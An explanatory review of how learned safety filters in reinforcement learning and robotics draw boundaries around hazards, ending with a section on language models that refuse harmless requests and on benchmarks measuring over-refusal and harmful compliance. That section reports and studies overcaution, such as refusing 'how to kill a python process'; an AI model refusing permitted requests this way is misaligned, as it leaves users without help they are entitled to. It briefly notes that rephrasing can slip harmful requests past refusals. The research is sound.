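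Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE on a simulated car with distance sensors, in four tasks where hitting an obstacle ended the episode. ADVICE had about half as many collisions during training as other methods. The main comparison includes only collisions after the shield switches on, but ADVICE also had fewer collisions over the whole run than a penalty method active from the first episode. The conservative safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues prevented few collisions. Bethell and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, since only crashes were labeled unsafe in the critic's training.

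ADVICE traded some reward for safety. In one task, six obstacles formed a wall with a gap just wide enough for the car. Most of the other agents drove through the gap, while the agent with ADVICE took the long way around. The reward function penalized every move away from the goal, so the detour lowered the reward even when the car arrived. In a related task with randomly placed obstacles, doubling the time limit brought ADVICE's reward close to that of the other methods, which suggests that the lost reward came largely from slower routes. It is debatable whether the boundary was too wide at the gap, because the car's actions were noisy and driving through really did risk a crash.

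A shield trained on randomly placed obstacles also worked in the task with the fixed wall, where it cut collisions by more than half over 1,000 episodes. Transfer in this direction is easier because random layouts cover many more arrangements than one fixed layout.

Requiring more safe votes reduced collisions and slightly lowered reward, as in the track example, but the effect may be small. In tests of different time windows for the automatic adjustment, one setting kept the requirement at three votes almost throughout and others often raised it to five, yet all had between 50 and 58 collisions in 1,000 episodes. If the encoder separates safe from unsafe examples well, the five neighbors usually agree, so requiring five safe votes instead of three makes little difference.

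A theorem in the paper bounds the chance of a wrong verdict by

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{w^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *w* is the gap between the closest safe and unsafe encodings and σ measures the noise in the encodings. A gap of twice the noise gives a bound of 14%, and three times the noise gives about 1%. But the proof assumes that, apart from noise, a new safe example is closer to the remembered safe examples than to the unsafe ones by at least the whole gap. Whether that holds for unfamiliar states is the very question a user of the shield would want answered.

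The method's main drawback is that the agent starts training without the shield. Switching the shield on sooner avoids some early collisions, but it leaves the encoder with fewer examples to learn from, so the shield prevents fewer collisions afterwards. Training also took 12 to 24 hours per run, compared with 3 to 5 hours for the other methods.

### Distance to the average accident

*Enhance Exploration in SafeRL with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) also trains encodings so that states that are similarly safe or unsafe end up close together, but it replaces the vote with an average distance. It treats the current state as unsafe if its average distance to the remembered unsafe states is below 2.5.

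A shield that uses the average distance to all remembered accidents can miss a danger close to one group of them. Suppose states have one-dimensional encodings, with half of the accidents near 0 and the other half near 10. A new state at 0 closely matches known accidents, but its average distance is about 5, so it passes. The rule works only if training has drawn all accidents into one cluster. A nearest-neighbor vote can handle several clusters.

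The paper compares this check with an older method whose definition of danger comes from related environments. In a grid world with lava, the older method's boundary was so wide that the agent earned no reward. The distance check gave the agent more room to explore than the older method did, but it also led to more safety violations.

### A cap borrowed from the closest demonstration

An agent that learns only from safe demonstrations has no examples of unsafe states, so it can only measure its distance from the safe ones. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) use this distance to limit the estimates of future reward for unfamiliar states. Their method, SafeQIL, changes the estimates from which the agent learns its policy rather than blocking actions.

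A classifier estimates the probability φ that a state belongs to the demonstrations. The lower this probability, the more SafeQIL replaces the task reward with a penalty of log φ, which is −0.1 at a φ of 0.9 and −2.3 at 0.1. SafeQIL also finds the closest demonstrated state and calculates the value *Q̂* of what the expert did there. It then adds the following term to the training loss, weighted by 1 − φ:

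$$\big(\max(Q(s,a),\,\hat Q) - \hat Q\big)^2$$

If the closest demonstrated step is worth 8 and the network assigns 12 to an action in the unfamiliar state, the excess of 4 adds 16 to the loss before weighting. If the network assigns 5, the term is zero. The term therefore penalizes values in unfamiliar states only when they exceed the value of the closest demonstrated step.

The cap is loose wherever experts pass close to a hazard on their way to a large reward. The closest demonstrated state is then very valuable, so the hazard next to it gets a high cap. Only the penalty discourages the agent from entering the hazard there.

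Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations, controlled by keyboard, for each of four simulated tasks. They compared SafeQIL with an agent that had no constraints, with VICRL, which infers an explicit constraint from demonstrations, and with SAC-GAIL, which rewards the agent for resembling the expert. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average safety cost:

| Task | No constraints | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | Human |
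|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past hazards | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle inside boundaries | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press the right button | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost in every task, by 30% to 93% compared with the agent without constraints. It also earned less than half of that agent's reward in every task, and its final reward was negative in two of them. These are averages over only three training runs, and the cost in the button task varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 73.

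SafeQIL gave up more reward than safety required, since the human earned more in three tasks without violating any constraint. SafeQIL also still ran into hazards, so its boundary seems to be too wide in some places and too tight in others. Part of the lost reward may have another cause, however. In the pushing task, even the unconstrained agent earned only 1.5, so that task was evidently hard to learn with or without a boundary.

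The experiments provide only weak support for looking up the closest demonstration. On the goal task, Papadopoulos and Vouros removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 34.2 ± 2.7 |
| Cap not chosen by similarity | 3.7 ± 2.5 | 30.3 ± 19.1 |
| No cap | 4.3 ± 4.4 | 29.0 ± 14.0 |
| Values forced to equal the cap | −10.6 ± 7.8 | 15.5 ± 8.7 |
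| No penalty for unfamiliar states | 1.1 ± 0.9 | 45.0 ± 5.0 |

The average cost was slightly lower without the cap. The cap's apparent benefit is that results varied less between runs, but this is hard to establish from three runs. The penalty for unfamiliar states made a clearer difference to the cost.

The measure of closeness is also crude. SafeQIL uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their magnitudes. Sensor readings of (0.1, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8) count as identical, although one could come from a distant obstacle and the other from a near one. The printed formula selects the demonstrated state with the lowest similarity, which is probably a misprint.

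Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that SafeQIL depends on the coverage and quality of the demonstrations, on the classifier and on this simple lookup, and that weaknesses in these can cause "over- or underconservatism in poorly covered parts of the state space". The classifier can cause both errors. If it rates a safe state as unfamiliar because no expert went there, the penalty drives the agent away. If it rates a dangerous state as similar to the demonstrated ones, the agent receives the ordinary reward with almost no penalty or cap.

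More demonstrations did not fix this. With two, four and eight times as many, most of the methods tested got worse. In the goal task, with eight times as many, SafeQIL's average cost plus one standard deviation was slightly above that of the unconstrained agent. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the human's driving style changed over several days of recording, so the demonstrations paired similar states with different actions and the lookup returned conflicting caps. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible for a method that relies on a single closest example.

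### Remembering only the exact mistake

A shield can also set the distance threshold to zero. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) store each catastrophic action in a table with the state in which the agent took it, and forbid only those exact pairs. If the labels are correct, this shield never forbids a safe action, and the agent never repeats a catastrophic action in the same state. But in the lava corridor, one fall would rule out only one action in one cell, and the agent would have to fall again to learn about the next cell.

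The table has to contain the action that made the accident unavoidable, which may come many steps before the accident. Shperberg and colleagues assume the agent is told which action this was. They suggest that a simulator run backward, or investigators like those who examine plane crashes, could identify it.

The test environment is a grid in which some tiles may be covered with lava. The agent can't see the lava and receives only a code for the current arrangement, so it can't use a mistake in one arrangement to learn about any other. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and stepping into lava loses 1,000. The agent with the table quickly learned the best route. An agent using the same learning algorithm without a table mostly ended up standing still, perhaps because it kept repeating heavily penalized mistakes. When ten agents shared one table, they found the best route about ten times faster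 than agents with separate tables.

These results show the value of never repeating a mistake, but the environment was designed so that generalizing could not help. Bethell and colleagues tested a simulated car in tasks where it could. They gave the car a table of past collisions, with all sensor readings rounded to one decimal place. In one task the car had 32 readings between 0 and 1, so there were 11<sup>32</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>33</sup>, possible combinations. The table blocked no actions in any task, and the car crashed about as often as it did without a shield.

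Shperberg and colleagues discuss two alternatives for when the table grows too large. A Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a set, flags every recorded mistake but sometimes also flags actions that were never recorded. These false alarms depend on how the filter stores its entries, not on whether the action is dangerous. A trained classifier generalizes to new mistakes but may forget old ones, so Shperberg and colleagues propose combining it with a table.

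### States that behave alike

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that generalizes by comparing the results of actions instead of measuring distance. The shield records which actions the agent took and what followed, and merges two points in this record if the same actions led to the same results from both. After merging them, it predicts that actions that led to an accident from one point will also do so from the other. Positions on opposite sides of a wall stay separate, however close they are, because the same step has different results from each.

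With little data, many states seem to behave alike. Two positions where the robot has only ever waited look the same, even if one is next to a cliff. The standard merging algorithm combines states unless it finds a contradiction, so early in training it often makes the shield forbid safe actions. Waga and colleagues therefore require a long enough sequence of matching results before a merge. They also permit any action whose result is unknown, so the shield's prohibitions don't extend to situations where the agent has no experience.

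In seven simulated tasks, their shield led to fewer training episodes with unwanted behavior than either no shield or a shield that did not merge states. In a car-racing task the reduction was about 77% compared with no shield. The effect on the finished agents was uneven:

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, merging shield | Safe test runs, no shield | Safe test runs, merging shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
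| Taxi | −147.6 | −92.9 | 57% | 100% |
| Car racing | 375.5 | 622.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Two robots in a grid | 0.37 | 0.07 | 80% | 73% |
| Sidewalk | 0.93 | 0.67 | 93% | 89% |

Waga and colleagues think that in the grid and sidewalk tasks, the shield wrongly generalized from past accidents to useful actions, which kept the agent from exploring them. The resulting agents were less capable and slightly less safe.

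### Computing the margin from a model

If a complete model of the environment is available, a shield needs no remembered states. The Tempest tool described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* calculates the risk of every action in every state as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

where *P* is the probability of landing in state *s′* and *p*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest probability of eventual failure that any policy can achieve from there. The shield blocks the action if its risk exceeds a threshold. If every action does, it permits only the least risky.

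The distance an agent must keep from a hazard then follows from the dynamics and the threshold. Suppose an agent moves on a wide stretch of slippery ground beside lava. At each step it goes where it intends with a probability of 90%, and otherwise slides one tile toward the lava. If it retreats from *d* tiles away, its chance of ever sliding in is (1/9)<sup>*d*</sup>. Moving parallel to the lava for one step and then retreating carries the following risks:

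| Tiles from the lava | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if it slides 10% of the time | 20% | 2.2% | 0.25% | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
| Risk if it slides 20% of the time | 40% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.16% | 0.04% |

With a threshold of 1%, the agent may walk alongside the lava three tiles away on less slippery ground and four tiles away on more slippery ground. With a threshold of 0.1%, it must stay at least four and six tiles away, respectively. The method does not require choosing a fear radius or a number of votes.

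The paper's experiment used a similar grid with a 10% chance of slipping and tested shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. Both shields kept the agent at a minimum distance from the lava. The agents earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents, which a threshold above zero allows.

In another grid, an opponent patrolled the route to the goal. The shield blocked every action that could lead to capture if the opponent always made the worst possible move for the agent. This could have made the boundary too wide, since the opponent actually followed a fixed route, but the agent still learned quickly to reach the goal. Without a shield, the agent kept getting caught and earned little reward.

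If the model is wrong, the calculated risk will be wrong too. Suppose the model assumes a 10% chance of sliding and the true chance is 20%. A threshold of 1% then lets the agent walk three tiles from the lava, where the real risk is 2.5%. If the model assumes 20% and the true chance is 10%, the shield needlessly forbids the third tile. Tempest also has to list every state individually, which limits it to small environments. For the simulated car, it would have to list the same 2 × 10<sup>33</sup> combinations of sensor readings that made the table of exact mistakes useless, so someone would first have to reduce the 32 readings to a few features that matter for safety.

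## A robot filter that treats uncertain predictions as failures

Tempest needs a complete model of the environment and a manageable list of states. A robot that works from camera images has neither, but it can learn approximate versions of both from recordings. A world model is a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how those numbers change after each action. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a safety filter that uses these predictions to decide which actions to stop. Where the recordings are sparse, wrong predictions can make a dangerous path look safe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) therefore count any sufficiently uncertain prediction as a failure. Their filter, UNISafe,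 prevented many accidents that the earlier one missed, but it left more tasks unfinished.

### Searching for a way out

The earlier filter, which Seo and colleagues call LatentSafe, learns from recordings in which each moment is labeled safe or failed. The world model learns to turn images into latent states, predict how actions change those states, and identify which states are failures. In the robot-arm tasks, a latent state is a list of 1,536 numbers that summarizes two camera images and the arm's position.

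After training, the model can simulate the future without a camera, because each prediction serves as the starting point for the next. Within these simulations, the filter learns a safety value for each latent state *z*:

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\big\}$$

Here ℓ(*z*) is negative if *z* is a failure and positive otherwise, and *z′* is the predicted state after action *a*. Training uses a version with a discount factor. The value is the lowest margin along the best available route. If the margins on that route are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the value is 0.3. A negative value means that every continuation leads to failure, so the state lies in the model's predicted backward reachable tube.

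Before each action, the filter predicts the resulting state. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest value.

### The car that jumped to safety

Seo and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a simulated car that must avoid a circle and a rectangle. The training data included no drives into the rectangle. When the world model simulated one, the predicted car reached the rectangle and then reappeared in a safe place some distance away. The filter therefore rated a path into the rectangle as safe, and its boundary was too tight. The same error can hide a known hazard if the data near it are sparse, because the simulation may predict an escape that does not exist.

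Researchers call such predictions hallucinations. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) studied them using a model with 350 million parameters and a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks. Hallucinations were concentrated in situations that the data rarely covered. For example, a model shown an unfamiliar maze may reproduce the agent and the goal correctly but fill in the walls of a maze from its training data. A filter that relied on this prediction would check for collisions with the wrong walls.

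### Uncertainty as a second kind of failure

UNISafe adds an ensemble of five or ten small networks, which learn separately from the same recordings to predict the next latent state. Each network gives a best estimate and a spread. The spread represents noise, and differences between the estimates represent epistemic uncertainty, since networks with different random starting weights tend to agree only where the data leave them little choice. UNISafe separates the two with a measure called the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

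$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(f_k)$$

where *f<sub>k</sub>* is the prediction of network *k*, *K* is the number of networks, and the entropy *H* measures how spread out a prediction is. The first term is the total uncertainty of the pooled predictions, and the second subtracts the average noise. With two networks that predict a single number, the measure gives:

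| Best estimates | Spread of each prediction | Uncertainty *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 and 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 and 14 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 and 14 | 4 | 0.12 |

Noise alone produces no uncertainty on this measure, and a gap of 4 counts for much less when both networks expect a noisy outcome.

The ensemble has to evaluate the current state and action together. The predicted next state alone is not enough, because the car that jumped ends up in an ordinary place. In one test, a version that checked only whether predicted states were familiar rated 44% of unsafe states as safe.

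UNISafe then replaces the margin in the safety value with

$$\min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\}$$

where ε is the uncertainty threshold and κ a positive constant. If *u* exceeds ε, the margin is negative and the step counts as a failure, even if the predicted state looks safe. The value of a route is its lowest margin, so a safe landing after the jump does not cancel it. The filter also looks ahead for both kinds of failure and intervenes while the robot can still avoid them. This is a sharper rule than that of the uncertainty-weighted critics, which add caution by degrees.

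If even the substitute action has an uncertainty above ε, the robot should halt and wait for a human. In a demonstration with blocks of unfamiliar colors, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working, but larger changes to the scene made the robot halt.

### What the threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration, which Mootz and colleagues applied to recorded hazards. Nobody has recordings of unknown hazards, so Seo and colleagues apply it to familiar runs instead. For a task with 100 calibration runs, the procedure is:

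1. Measure the uncertainty at every step of each run.
2. For each run, find the level that only 5% of its steps exceed.
3. Sort the 100 levels and set ε to the 96th lowest.

If a new run comes from the same distribution, there is at least a 95% probability that no more than 5% of its steps will exceed ε. In the Jenga experiment, Seo and colleagues had only 30 calibration runs and set both limits to 10%. At 15 camera images per second, a run from the same distribution could average 1.5 false alarms per second and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee's 90% probability is an average over possible calibration sets. With 30 runs, the probability for a given set has a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

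The guarantee limits how often UNISafe treats familiar steps as unfamiliar, which is one way for its boundary to be too wide. It puts no limit on how many dangerous, unfamiliar steps fall below ε. Seo and colleagues tested other thresholds on a simulated car whose training data contained no failures at all:

| Threshold | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated value minus 0.3 | 3% | 15% |
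| Calibrated value | 5% | 7% |
| Calibrated value plus 0.3 | 56% | 1% |

The calibrated threshold worked well here, but a slightly higher one would have missed more than half of the unsafe states. The calibration data contain no unfamiliar states, so calibration cannot show how close the threshold is to the point where misses rise sharply. Seo and colleagues also considered a rule that allows no false alarms in a familiar run, but it set the threshold too high and let too many unfamiliar steps through.

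This calibration covers only the detector, and Seo and colleagues leave a guarantee for the complete filter to future work. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) addresses that problem for similar learned filters. It uses calibration to adjust when the filter intervenes, then tests the safety of the whole system with the adjusted filter running.

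### A car, a stack of blocks and a Jenga tower

In the test without recorded failures, the car learned from 1,000 drives that stayed out of two forbidden strips. UNISafe's fallback policy then kept it safe in 97% of drives from random starting points. With the best alternative measure of uncertainty, which did not separate noise from lack of data, the figure was 94%.

A second car test had a round obstacle and 1,000 expert drives that stayed well clear of it. Seo and colleagues added different numbers of random drives, some of which hit the obstacle. The table gives each filter's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe ones:

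| Random drives added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSafe | 50% | 79% | 84% | 75% | 97% | 97% |
| UNISafe | 84% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 97% | 97% |

Treating uncertainty as failure helped only when the data covered the dangerous states poorly. With data from 50 random drives, LatentSafe classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. UNISafe's fallback policy did better only from difficult starting points. From 181 such points where the car faced the obstacle, it avoided a crash in 82% of drives, compared with 63% for LatentSafe's. Across all roughly 10,000 possible starting points, the rates were 97% for UNISafe and 98% for LatentSafe.

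In the second task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues tested the filters on two task policies, one that had learned by trial and error and one that imitated 200 safe examples. A harder version of the task varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that succeeded, failed and ran out of time:

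| Task policy | No filter | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 58 / 41 / 1 | 68 / 30 / 1 | 72 / 20 / 8 |
| Imitation | 52 / 44 / 4 | 42 / 51 / 7 | 57 / 15 / 28 |
| Trial and error, harder task | 48 / 52 / 0 | 51 / 49 / 0 | 64 / 22 / 14 |
| Imitation, harder task | 17 / 58 / 25 | 18 / 62 / 20 | 38 / 31 / 31 |

UNISafe cut failures by roughly half or more in every row. The imitating policy failed more often with LatentSafe than with no filter, apparently because LatentSafe overrated the safety of unfamiliar actions and chose them as substitutes.

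For the imitating policy on the normal task, UNISafe reduced failures by 29 percentage points but raised successes by only 5, because most of the avoided failures became timeouts. For the policy trained by trial and error, most of the avoided failures became successes.

Several other filters, tested with the first policy on the normal task, show which parts of the method matter:

- A version that mixed noise with lack of data had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe (18%), but 28% of its runs timed out and only 54% succeeded. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore mainly prevented needless interventions.
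- A filter that learned only from successful runs, and so had to treat every failure as unfamiliar, failed in 28% of runs. Recorded failures were still useful.
- Two filters with a general pessimism like that of Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic failed in 33% and 41% of runs. Seo and colleagues explain that such pessimism shifts all the safety values, so that zero no longer marks the edge of the unsafe region.

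They also trained a task policy with a penalty for uncertain predictions and no filter. Like intrinsic fear, the penalty left the dangerous actions available. The policy failed in 63% of runs on the normal task and 95% on the harder one. Adding UNISafe reduced these rates to 26% and 36%.

In the third task, a real robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower without knocking the tower over, then place the block on top. The world model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. With UNISafe running, a person steering the arm by remote control could tilt and pull the block freely, and the filter corrected erratic movements that might have brought the tower down.

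Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 82% of replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe, even though LatentSafe had a stricter intervention threshold. UNISafe replaced 19% of the actions, and LatentSafe replaced 8%.

This is strong evidence that UNISafe catches dangers the older filter misses, but it doesn't show how often UNISafe intervenes needlessly. Every replay came from a run that had ended badly, and the paper reports no success rate for the Jenga task. This matters because an alarm can do more harm than good. *RESCUE* (2026) examined alarms in 1,562 episodes of robot control by simulating what would have happened with and without an intervention. Some alarms that predicted failures well made the overall outcome worse once the evaluation included false alarms, timing and the downsides of intervening.

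### When the unfamiliar is harmless

One of the car tests required an exception to the rule that uncertainty means failure. The car could avoid the round obstacle by swerving out of the area the data covered. This was safe, but predictions outside that area were highly uncertain, so UNISafe would have treated a successful escape as a failure. Seo and colleagues prevented this by tracking the car's true position and switching off the uncertainty penalty outside the area, which required knowing in advance that it was safe there.

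Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a more serious case with a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. They disturbed the world model by changing the length of its time steps or delaying its images. Under these disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters but often did not finish the task. Its uncertainty kept crossing the threshold, so the fallback policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that networks disagree more often in a complicated scene with many kinds of contact.

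After each step, their own filter compares the predicted latent state with the one computed from the new camera image. It uses the recent errors to calculate a radius meant to cover about 80% of them, then judges the next action by the worst safety value within that radius of the prediction. If the predicted state has a value of 0.4 but another state within the radius has a value of −0.1, the filter intervenes. The radius is small while the predictions are accurate, even in an unfamiliar place, and grows when they turn out wrong, so the filter does not avoid states just because they are unfamiliar.

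With the disturbed model, this filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe. It also left more tasks unfinished than before the disturbance, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume work after an interruption. The filter starts with the largest permitted radius, but it can later widen its margin only after a prediction has been wrong, a limitation it shares with *Fear Field*.

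How a filter intervenes also affects how many tasks the robot completes. UNISafe either permits an action or replaces it completely. Nakamura and colleagues instead adjust the action smoothly, and report that this doubled the rate of completed tasks compared with earlier filters that switch abruptly.

Avoiding everything unfamiliar also keeps the robot from collecting the data that would show which unfamiliar states are safe, as in Denrell's hot stove effect. Hansen and Wang instead sent agents toward situations where their model was likely to hallucinate. With 50 such runs for each of ten new tasks, average performance rose from 0.28 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same amount of human play raised it to 0.36. These were simulations, where running into an unknown hazard does no damage.

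*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise called Dyna-SAuR. Its filter avoids both failures and uncertain regions, as UNISafe does, but the robot keeps collecting data inside the permitted region. Each round of data improves the model, so the uncertain region shrinks and the filter permits more. SafeOpt expands its safe set in a similar way, although Dyna-SAuR offers no proof of safety. The paper reports about a hundredth as many failures as with methods that only keep the expected cost below a limit.

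### When danger looks familiar

UNISafe's boundary can still be too tight, because a prediction can be wrong without being uncertain. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. All the networks in the ensemble had learned the old speed, so they agreed on the wrong position. UNISafe's uncertainty was about the same inside the zone as outside and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

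The car also crashed with Huriot and colleagues' adaptive filter. That filter checks whether its safety ratings are consistent with each other, and ratings learned from the same wrong model can pass this check. Cao and Bansal's filter avoided the crash because the camera images showed the car further along than predicted.

They found a similar contrast on a real robot that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. When the dustpan jerked, UNISafe detected the unfamiliar movement and prevented most of the failures that Cao and Bansal's filter prevented. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best of the older filters (which include UNISafe) rescued half as many runs as Cao and Bansal's. A delayed image looks just like the training images, so the ensemble's predictions tend to agree.

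Uncertainty can even fall as predictions get worse. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the type of world model UNISafe uses on four simulated movement tasks. They had the model simulate 50 steps from unfamiliar states and compared the predicted body positions with the true ones. The ensemble's disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while the position error kept growing. The simulations seemed to drift back toward states common in training.

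This drift is a gradual version of the car's jump. UNISafe can catch a sudden jump if the ensemble disagrees at that step, but a slow drift might never raise that disagreement above the threshold. Berger and colleagues did not test UNISafe. They suspect the drift comes from how these world models represent states. If so, a better measure of uncertainty would not be enough to fix it.

The latent state may also omit the danger altogether, as in the maze of Mootz and colleagues, and an ensemble that receives the same latent state cannot correct the omission. One of their designs, like UNISafe, trains the world model on safety labels and predictions together. It came close to its target of 2% missed hazards overall, but it missed 12% of the hazards caused by the block and rejected 32% of safe actions. The shield trained only on safety labels missed 3% of the block hazards and rejected half as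 many safe actions.

UNISafe deliberately leaves noise out of its uncertainty measure and judges actions by their expected safety. An action that usually works can therefore pass the filter even if it occasionally ends badly. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the robot cannot measure.

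LUCID, their successor to UNISafe, judges each action by its worst plausible outcome. An optimizer searches for the most harmful next state close to the world model's prediction. Without limits, this search would find impossible states in which almost any action looks fatal, so LUCID excludes them with out-of-distribution detection and sets the limits of the search with conformal calibration. On a real robot arm, this reduced the filter's failure rate from 44% to 13%. When the robot used the same worst-case predictions to choose among several actions proposed by its task policy, its success rate rose from 35% to 70%.

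## Language models that refuse harmless requests

For a language model, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. The neighbors of a harmful request are requests that share its words or topic, and many of them are harmless. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program but resembles a question about killing a snake. Refusing a harmless request like this one is called over-refusal, and it means the boundary around what the model refuses is too wide.

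A language model depends on people or other models to label requests as harmful or harmless. It can't learn the boundary from its own failures, because the harm from a bad reply usually happens later and elsewhere, when someone acts on it. When a robot knocks over a tower of blocks, by contrast, the failure is obvious and its filter can learn from it.

### Why harmless words trigger refusals

A language model first learns to continue text of all kinds, which does not specifically train it to refuse requests. Developers then train it on sample conversations, some pairing a harmful request with a refusal and others pairing a harmless request with a useful answer. This training favors any pattern that separates the two groups. Likely harm is one such pattern, but vocabulary is often easier to learn.

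Suppose that 200 of the harmful requests and 2 of the harmless ones in the training data contain the word "kill". A model that refuses whenever the word appears gets 99% of these examples right, so training puts little pressure on it to learn a better rule. But most people who later use the word may have harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer process or weeds, and the model would refuse them too.

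*XSTest* (2023), an early test for this error, attributes it to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain safety-related words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that the problem extends beyond single words. The paper extracts "refusal triggers", the cues that a model has come to associate with refusing, and measures how close harmless requests are to them in meaning. The model was more likely to reject requests that were closer to a trigger, across different degrees of rephrasing. It behaves somewhat like a shield that compares new states with records of past accidents, so it can reject a harmless request that is close in topic to a harmful one.

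A boundary that depends on wording can also be too tight, because unusual phrasing may carry a harmful request past it.

### Testing for both errors

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. Paired tests therefore also include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and count errors on each type separately.

XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones for contrast. Several leading models of the time refused many of the harmless prompts. One version of Llama 2 rejected a question about how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful", while another answered it. System prompts, which are standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, changed how often the models refused, but none of those tested reliably kept a model safe without also making it too cautious.

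Writing such prompts by hand is slow, so *OR-Bench* (2024) used language models to turn harmful requests into harmless ones that still look suspicious. It produced 80,000 of these, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, and added 600 harmful prompts. Models that rejected more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. Some cases are debatable, such as an example OR-Bench cites from OpenAI in which a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OR-Bench treats answering as the correct response, although a shoplifter could use the same information.

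The score also depends on what counts as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told its human evaluators to also count as refusals replies that look helpful but withhold the core information, and replies that dwell on risks instead of addressing the question. A program that only searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss both.

Recent models rarely refuse harmless requests on broad tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports both errors for five of the company's models, on single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. The columns for the API, the interface that programmers use, show results without a system prompt. The columns for claude.ai, the company's chat service, show results with a system prompt that contains safety instructions.

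| Model | Harmful requests answered harmfully, API | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmful requests answered harmfully, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.14% | 0.01% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 1.49% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | 0.03% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 0.35% | 1.21% | 0.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29% | 0.40% | 1.71% | 0.91% |

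In the API results, harmful answers decrease as needless refusals increase, although some differences between neighboring rows are within the margin of error. The system prompt produces the same tradeoff. For Fable 5, it halved harmful answers but raised needless refusals from almost none to about one in 200.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the requests are harmful. Suppose 99 in 100 requests on these sensitive topics are harmless. For every 10,000 requests, the system prompt would then prevent between one and two harmful answers and cause about 48 needless refusals, or roughly 30 for each harmful answer prevented.

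Models can also differ in how accurately they separate harmful requests from harmless ones. On claude.ai, Sonnet 4.6 refused more harmless requests and complied with more harmful ones than Opus 4.8, so it was less accurate, not just stricter or looser.

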